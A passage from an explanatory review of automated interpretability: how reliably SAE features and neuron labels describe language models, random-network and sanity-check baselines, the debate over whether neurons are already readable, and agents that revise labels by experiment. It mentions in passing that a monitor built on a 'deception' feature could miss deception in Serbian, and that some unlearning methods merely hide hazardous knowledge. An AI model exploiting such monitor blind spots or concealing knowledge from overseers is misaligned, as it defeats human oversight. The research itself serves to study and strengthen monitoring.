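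Karne took 300 English sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased them, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected some. The features came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's published collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, and the labels came from Neuronpedia. The main tests used Gemma 3 27B and dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer.

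The features seem to carry meaning across languages. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it shared 39% of the features active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. To test the labels, Karne picked features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content rather than, say, punctuation. Karne counted a miss when the feature was inactive at the end of another version of the same sentence.

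| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about Hu, the Chinese leader, but not on the Cyrillic version. Choosing features that respond to English and Russian makes the miss rates for those languages look better. It does not favour either Serbian script, but the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53.

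Karne suspects that the cause is training data. In a large public web archive, English is the main language of 40 to 45% of pages, Russian of 6 to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian is more common in Latin script than in Cyrillic. This order is consistent with the explanation, but the study did not test the explanation directly.

A better-worded label might not have helped. The pattern was the same with labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite, and when features whose labels did not describe content were included. The problem is how widely the features respond, and the labels give no sign of it. An auditor who used a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a chatbot could miss deception in Serbian, unless a related feature became active instead. Karne did not check whether one does. A possible remedy is to give explainers examples from several languages and flag features that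 respond inconsistently.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Even a label that is accurate everywhere may reveal little about what the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by labelling the features of networks with random weights. These networks produce gibberish, so a method that detects learned computation should find little in them.

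They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start and end of the model. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared, even if it had appeared before.

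Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens for each version of the model, then used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 features per SAE. Fuzzing scores for the random networks were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's, and detection scores followed a similar pattern. In the largest model, the trained version's scores appeared to drop in the later layers.

The labels for the random networks are often reasonable. In a random version of the largest model, a feature in layer 24 was active on the word "tasks", and its label described nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. Random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can pick that up. Suppose the input is a sum of a few items from a dictionary, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a table of random weights W gives

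Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few items are present, so a second dictionary can recover them. The control scores poorly because it removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations look sparser than the input, but did not determine which effect matters more.

A high score shows that a label predicts when a feature is active. The label for the "tasks" feature does this, but the network that contains the feature is random and has learned nothing, so the score must come from the network's architecture and regularities in the text. If labels for trained and random networks both get high scores, a high score is little evidence that a feature reflects something the trained network learned, and even less evidence that anyone understands how the network uses it.

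The trained networks differed from the random ones in a way that average scores hid. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words with a common theme that the label captured. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more were harder to label. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual averages do not show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

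### Better controls and tests by intervention

Some other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with a billion weights. The trained model did much better on most tests of whether features pick out concepts people chose in advance, but only slightly better on automated labelling scores. The random model scored higher on one intervention test, though this may be misleading because the test's classifiers were much less accurate on that model to begin with.

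*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a formal statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Besides fully randomising a network, researchers could re-randomise one part of it, rotate its activations at random, or use a copy from partway through training. A partly trained copy is a stricter comparison than a fully randomised network because it already has some of the trained network's abilities. In the paper's tests on probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), comparison with random networks eliminated some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

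Another approach keeps the trained model and randomises the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues found that an untrained SAE scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for random labels and well below the 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, or kept near them, while the rest could adapt. The best of these baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated labelling and 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out concepts with single features.

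It also did as well on an intervention test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. That test edits one fact about a subject, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same. Changing the model's output as intended is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

These results are less damning than the averages suggest, because the best baseline could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly all directions are close to right angles to it. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared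 with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues instead used fixed random weights to determine when each feature is active, only about 30% of features got labelling scores above 0.7. Training the dictionary does help, but partly random dictionaries still score surprisingly well on the usual tests.

Their tests on artificial data give a more direct reason for caution, because the true features were known. They built activations from 3,200 features and trained four types of SAE on them. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones.

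Interventions also need controls. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that an intervention trained to produce a certain output can create the effect it is supposed to reveal. It recommends comparing the result with that of replacing the whole activation at the same place, which shows how much effect the network itself produces there. The warning may apply to the Paris test, since its program learns which features to swap.

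*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random features as a control in tasks that combine two facts, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The experimenters swap a group of features labelled with one concept for a group labelled with another, then repeat the swap with random features matched in number and layer. If only the labelled features change the answer as predicted, the effect is unlikely to come just from disturbing that many features. This tests whether the labelled concept matters, which a comparison with no intervention cannot do.

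An intervention can also show that a label describes a feature's inputs accurately but is useless for controlling the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that activates on words like "primary". When experimenters amplified it strongly, the model just repeated "school". Choosing features by their effect on the output, instead of by what activates them, made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective.

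A more drastic option is to change the subject model. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), the MLP in each layer receives only a sparse list of features, so it cannot use information the list leaves out. An SAE fitted to a finished model does not guarantee this. However, developers have to build the model this way from the start, and somebody still has to label the features and check the labels.

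## What to label: neurons or learned features, and what changes as models grow

Researchers can label a model's own neurons or the features of an SAE, a second network that only approximates the model. For several years most researchers preferred features, because neurons seemed too tangled to describe. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. The essay started a public dispute about whether researchers need learned features at all.

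### Why researchers turned to learned features

If the superposition hypothesis is right, unrelated concepts share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, and many other groupings would have worked about as well. A researcher would then learn almost nothing about how the network handles cats or cars from knowing that one neuron responds to both, so it makes sense to separate the concepts with an SAE first.

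Early measurements also found many neurons hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater had no hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI's project on GPT-2, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's labels captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, the same 1.7%.

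A dictionary of learned features loses information, as the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 did. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the loss from one SAE at a single layer could be equivalent to training the model with less than a hundredth of the computing power. Following a computation from layer to layer requires several SAEs at once, which may lose more. Studying neurons avoids this loss, provided that the neurons make sense.

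### The cat-and-car neuron again

The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata, who helped make the neuron famous, now thinks it detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on Cammarata's essay, describes how the mistake could have happened. Researchers used to study such neurons by having a program adjust an image until the neuron was as active as possible. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

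Cammarata's team kept the program close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. The neuron has no special connection with cats or cars. Narrow fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The other famous example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高, the team traced signals through the circuit and cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. Their output feeds both car and dog classification. Cammarata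 knows of no other published circuit of this kind, so there was never much direct evidence for superposition in image models.

InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to its architecture. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger version several neurons each respond to some of those kinds. If concepts shared neurons only because the model had too few of them, the small versions should have mixed cars with unrelated things, but they didn't.

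A more extreme test cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10, then retrained the network from scratch. 高 reports that all ten were still interpretable. One "curves and loops" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons detected the various circles.

This test may be easier to pass than it looks. Only rare features overlapped in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, and curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis does not clearly predict overlap in this layer. Rare concepts, such as a particular town or programming error, would be a better test, and language models contain far more of them.

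### Recursive generalization and the 90% figure

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts poles rather than neurons. In recent language models, a neuron's activation is roughly

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the residual stream as the MLP reads it, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero. The first part acts as a gate. When it is open, the sign of the activation depends on u·x, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some text and strongly negative on other text. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles can have different jobs.

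Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The 90% allows for small related offshoots, which Cammarata explains by what he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then from that to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic, and a label that mentioned only "iy" would miss some of the text that activates it.

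This explanation is plausible, but a long enough chain can link almost any two things. An example in 高 runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If that counts as one coherent function, almost any list could. The best safeguard is to watch the neuron during training, when the links should appear in order, each growing out of an earlier one. Cammarata says this holds wherever he has looked. A stricter test would give people the same number of randomly chosen passages and measure how often they find an equally convincing chain.

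The percentages also depend on several choices, as Cammarata readily admits:

- **How weak an activation counts.** A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Counting only strong activations gives it one job, and counting the weak ones gives it several related jobs. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.
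- **How to set the cut-off.** An auditor can keep a fixed percentage of a neuron's activations or everything above a fraction of its maximum. The two rules can include quite different passages.
- **What counts as one thing.** The same idiom in two languages could be one job or two.
- **Which way the tool looks.** Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The audit tool missed the connection because it looked only at earlier text.

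The jump from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a measure of progress on a single scale.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Requirement | A short label captures over half the variation in activation | One main job, possibly with related offshoots |
| Share that meets it | 1.7% | About 90% |

OpenAI's requirement was based on predicting a neuron's activations, so a neuron with a clear function could fail it because GPT-4 wrote a poor label or simulated the neuron badly. Cammarata's requirement is a judgment about coherence, which a neuron could meet even if no one could predict its activations well. Part of the difference between these figures surely comes from better tools and models, but we can't tell from them how much.

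### Testing neurons by what they do

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues tried to rule out three problems that would make neurons hopeless as units: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, their strong activations might be too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

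They first kept only the most active neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Cammarata's focus on strong activations is more reasonable given that weak ones matter much less. But the 2.9% rise is an average over ordinary text, and the effect on a rare ability could be larger.

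Tigges and colleagues next examined what the strong activations do. A neuron that is active on two kinds of text may do the same thing in both or something different in each. They therefore traced which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron on a given input, and which later parts use its output. They call this small network around the neuron a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one way the model uses the neuron.

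Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, and the others had only a few important modes. The paper describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A label written from the strongest activations could easily miss the tornado mode, and a deletion test averaged over many passages might miss it too. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

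A clustering method can produce tidy groups from almost any data, so the paper also includes random directions as baselines. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of activations. If random directions had modes as few and as tidy as those of neurons, tidiness would be no reason to prefer neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a reason to use controls even here, because causal analyses, like simpler methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Random directions in a trained network test whether neurons are better units than other mixtures of the same activations. Unlike a comparison with a random network, they don't test how much of the structure comes from training.

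Goodfire used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE features, this is less impressive for a neuron that rarely activates. If the neuron is active in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only 16% of the passages it flags will actually activate the neuron.

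The simulation test is more demanding because it checks the effect on the subject model. Tigges and colleagues deleted a neuron, which made the subject model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. In the neuron's high-activation range, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Bills and colleagues had tried a similar test on GPT-2 but found it too resource-intensive to use widely.

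Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be unlikely to make that possible. However, a description could pass this test by naming only the input that activates the neuron most, as the "iy" label would. The test therefore needs to be used with one that covers the neuron's other activations, as the simulation test partly does.

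### Reading what a neuron adds

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026 reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In the first, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrate on what a neuron writes to the residual stream. Each neuron has one fixed list of output weights, w, and when its activation is a, it changes the residual stream h to

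h + a·w

The context affects whether the neuron adds or subtracts w, and how much, but never changes w itself. A neuron can therefore respond to a wide range of text and still contribute a multiple of w each time.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model answer a question about a password-cracking tool and another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Judged only by its inputs, it looks as tangled as the cat-and-car neuron. The automated label by Choi and colleagues, which describes when the neuron is active, does not mention John.

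To read w, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced at Anthropic in July to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The weight-based labels described earlier come from multiplying a direction straight into the model's vocabulary, as if no layers came in between. The J-lens makes a rough allowance for the later layers. In outline, it computes

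scores = W · norm(J·w)

where W is the model's vocabulary table and J is a table of slopes. Each slope measures how much a number later in the model changes when a number at the neuron's layer changes slightly. The slopes differ from one input to the next, so the lens uses an average over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions give very noisy slopes that corrupt this average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

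Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 2 to 4% measures something else, the share of poles that nobody yet understands. A neuron could pass Shone and Dunlap's test and still be active in a puzzling variety of places, because they allow one output to serve many purposes. The test also depends on the J-lens, which gives its readings as words, so an output that marks a position in a list, for example, might not have a useful reading.

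Shone and Dunlap's other two findings address older objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had thought that models represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make labels from one layer little help in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it, though it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get the fact wrong. This is consistent with earlier findings that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Similarly, deleting a French-text neuron had little effect in the larger model. A researcher may be able to read each contribution to an answer without being able to change the answer through any one of them.

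*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most strongly, their automated labels and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour (steering) worked about as well as adding vectors trained for that purpose.

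Neuron labels are therefore most valuable when nobody has examples to train a classifier on, as with a new kind of misuse. A company that already has thousands of labelled examples should probably train one instead.

Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. Labels for the original model might therefore remain useful for later versions, which could save a lot of work. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, and studying the neurons helped show how.

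### What the critics dispute

Few critics deny that Goodfire has found some interpretable neurons, but they mostly question how much this implies. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review gathered to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

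Potts was responding to an essay presented as informal and as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire's paper has since supplied some of the missing measurements. Hilton's objection is harder to answer by adding labels. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure concerns a model's inner workings as a whole and Cammarata's concerns its neurons taken singly. Someone might know that one neuron adds "John" and another responds to the Titanic, and still have no idea how several hundred thousand such contributions produce a plan or a proof. Cammarata accepts part of this. *Media Monitor* reports that he does not consider the news a full solution and thinks it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

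Nanda's reaction fits a position his team took before the essay. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, announced that the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear directly on safety. For that purpose, whether neurons beat other tools at a practical task matters more than whether they are tidy. Shone and Dunlap's results on this are mixed: neurons do about as well as the alternatives at steering and usually worse at detection.

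The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so explanations that work on familiar text may be of limited use. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation of the model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt. A Titanic neuron that is active on a page about the Titanic does not meet this standard. The John neuron comes closer, because the prompts it was tested on concern passwords and the Bible, and the label predicts something about the answer.

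Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Models that are easy to read would make its tools more attractive, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest makes tests by people outside Goodfire more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the findings. Shone and Dunlap provide one such test, but they did not test the 90% figure.

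### More neurons per token as models grow

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, whereas Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons to keep and measured the rise in loss.

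In all four families of dense models (ones without experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
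|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, each doubling of the total number of neurons multiplied the number needed per token by about 1.8. Larger models therefore need a smaller fraction of their neurons for each token, but fully explaining any one prediction involves more neurons.

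The true rise may be steeper, because a 2.9% increase in loss harms a good model more than a poor one. Bushnaq makes the general point that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. In a made-up example, a small model has a loss of 3.5, a large one has 2.2, and no model can get below 1.7. A 2.9% increase widens the small model's gap above that minimum by 6% and the large model's by 13%. The same percentage limit therefore lets the large model lose more of what its extra training achieved, so a fairer comparison would probably require it to keep more neurons.

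The replication also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which works on every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it needed to keep 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

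Neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens each expert receives. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The model Goodfire studied may be different because its router depends much less on which token it is handling. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

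Labelling all of a model's neurons takes far fewer labels than labelling all of its learned features. Gemma 3 27B has 1.33 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, while its published dictionaries contain about 16 million features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* estimates that writing and evaluating each label costs $0.0235, so labelling the poles would cost about $63,000 and labelling the features about $380,000. Labelling neurons also doesn't require training a dictionary first.

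The number of neurons or features needed per token determines how many labels there are to read. At one label a second, reading the labels of 286,000 neurons for a single token would take 79 hours. Many questions need far fewer labels, because a researcher who asks why a model said "John" can ignore neurons that did not affect that word. Even so, another model would choose the relevant neurons and combine their labels, and people would then depend on its summary.

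If the percentage of active neurons that are not understood stays fixed, their number rises as models grow, so labelling has to become more complete to prevent that. At 2 to 4%, as in Cammarata's audit, the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 280 to 560 such neurons on each token and the largest has 5,700 to 11,400. These counts assume that the estimate for Qwen3-32B carries over to Gemma and that the neurons a model needs are typical. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

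Neurons also cover only the MLPs, so even perfect neuron labels would leave out attention. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to use learned groups of directions for the residual stream and a third method, which splits up the weights, for attention. In image models, a group of directions can represent a rabbit's ears and face as parts of one concept, whereas a dictionary of single directions might list them as unrelated features. Learned features may therefore remain useful for the parts of a model that have no neurons to label.

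## Agents that test labels by experiment

A label written from the passages that activate a unit is only a hypothesis, because several labels can fit the same passages. For example, if a feature is active on "video" in sentences about police footage and court exhibits, both "video" and "recorded evidence" fit. Testing which label is better requires a sentence for which they predict different results, such as one about a music video, where only "video" predicts activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, describe an AI agent that wrote sentences like this for a feature in Gemma 2 2B and found that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than to videos in general.

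An agent here means a language model that can call tools and use the results to choose its next step. Most of the explainers described so far get a fixed set of evidence and answer once. An agent can write new text, run the subject model on it and change the label if a prediction fails. This takes more compute per unit, and it is not clear that the labels end up better.

### Early agents and known answers

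In 2024, an MIT-led team introduced MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on vision models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it gives GPT-4V a question, such as what activates neuron 42, and tools to find the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. If a neuron is active on photographs of dogs on grass, for instance, the agent can edit out the grass and check whether the activation drops.

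The researchers evaluated descriptions of a neuron from MAIA, from an older one-shot method called MILAN and from people. For each description, a separate copy of GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones, which gave 42 prompts in all. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked, for each description, the seven prompts that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. A better description produces a larger gap in activation between the two sets.

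The MIT group also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions it knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to ones written by people. FIND, an earlier benchmark, also uses known descriptions, but for a large collection of functions. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and has to work out what the function does.

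Atkinson and Feucht report a similar test of SASC, a method that summarises the phrases that most activate a unit. It recovered 88% of the known descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could search. That text came from the same data as the descriptions, which probably made the task easier. Real neurons may also have no short correct description, so an agent that does well on artificial functions could still mislabel real neurons.

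### One feature through the loop

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published a system called InterpAgent in May 2026. One agent searches for features, another explains them, and a supervisor passes requests to both. The explaining agent starts from one or more candidate labels. In one case it started from GPT-4o-mini's label for feature 9004 in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model. That label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting.

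For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs the subject model on all 24 and compares the activations. One of its measures is Cohen's d:

d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / s

Here ā₊ and ā₋ are the average activations on the two sets of texts, and s is the typical spread within a set. A d above 0.8 counts as large. The original label for feature 9004 had a d of 0, so texts that fitted the label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The feature responds mainly to informal French, which the label didn't mention.

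The agent uses six other measures, including versions of detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding. It ranks the labels on each measure, averages the ranks, and writes a new label to improve on the measures where the best labels did worst. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that a label is too broad. The first revision for feature 9004 described colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and got a d of 2.24. The second was similar but also mentioned online communication, and got 2.53.

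The agent can also intervene on a feature, although this step is optional and does not normally affect the ranking. In another case, it had labelled a feature as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. Given the opening "Hello, my name is", the model normally wrote as Michael from the University of Iowa. With the feature amplified, it wrote as Carlos from the University of Costa Rica, and the chat version of the model changed its holiday recommendation from Italy to "España".

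The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same label stays on top, its average rank barely improves, and new controls reveal no mistakes. If two labels with different meanings both do well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. For feature 9004, the agent chose the second revision and a single meaning.

The other revisions make this choice less convincing. The third also described informal French about technology and troubleshooting, in nearly the same words as the first, but its d was −0.72, meaning that the controls activated the feature more than the texts meant to activate it. Since the wording hardly changed, the difference must come mostly from the texts the agent wrote. Some of the controls may also have been in French. If so, the feature may respond to informal French on any subject, yet all four revisions mention technology. Comparing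 French and English texts on both technology and other subjects would test this.

With GPT-4o-mini, the whole loop took 13 calls, about 17,000 tokens and three minutes per feature. It cost $0.0061, or 34 times as much as a single label. Running it on a million features would cost about $6,100.

### Comparisons with one-shot labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revised labels. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore about what one would expect if revision had no effect on label quality, and with GPT-4o-mini the original ranked first almost twice as often as chance would predict.

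The ranking is also questionable, because the fuzzing measure marks random tokens in an activating passage and gives the label a higher score if a judge agrees that those tokens caused the activation, even if they did not. A more informative test would compare the final label with the best of five one-shot labels, on texts not used to choose either.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for agents. Its system, DAFI, writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. In the paper's running example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so neither "cats" nor "affectionate words" would be a complete label.

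DAFI tests the input description with texts that should activate the feature and with near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the second that does not, the input score is

2AB / (A + B)

A label that is much too broad might have an A of 1 and a B of 0.5, for a score of 0.67. To test the output description, DAFI amplifies the feature, measures how much of the resulting increase in token scores the description covers, and subtracts a penalty for tokens the description wrongly includes. A judge model rates the connection from 1 to 5. The agent can revise whichever description fails without redoing the others.

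Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE, an agent that explains only inputs, with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' intervention-based labels, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The features came from Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score | Connection (1–5) | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
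| Intervention-based labels | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
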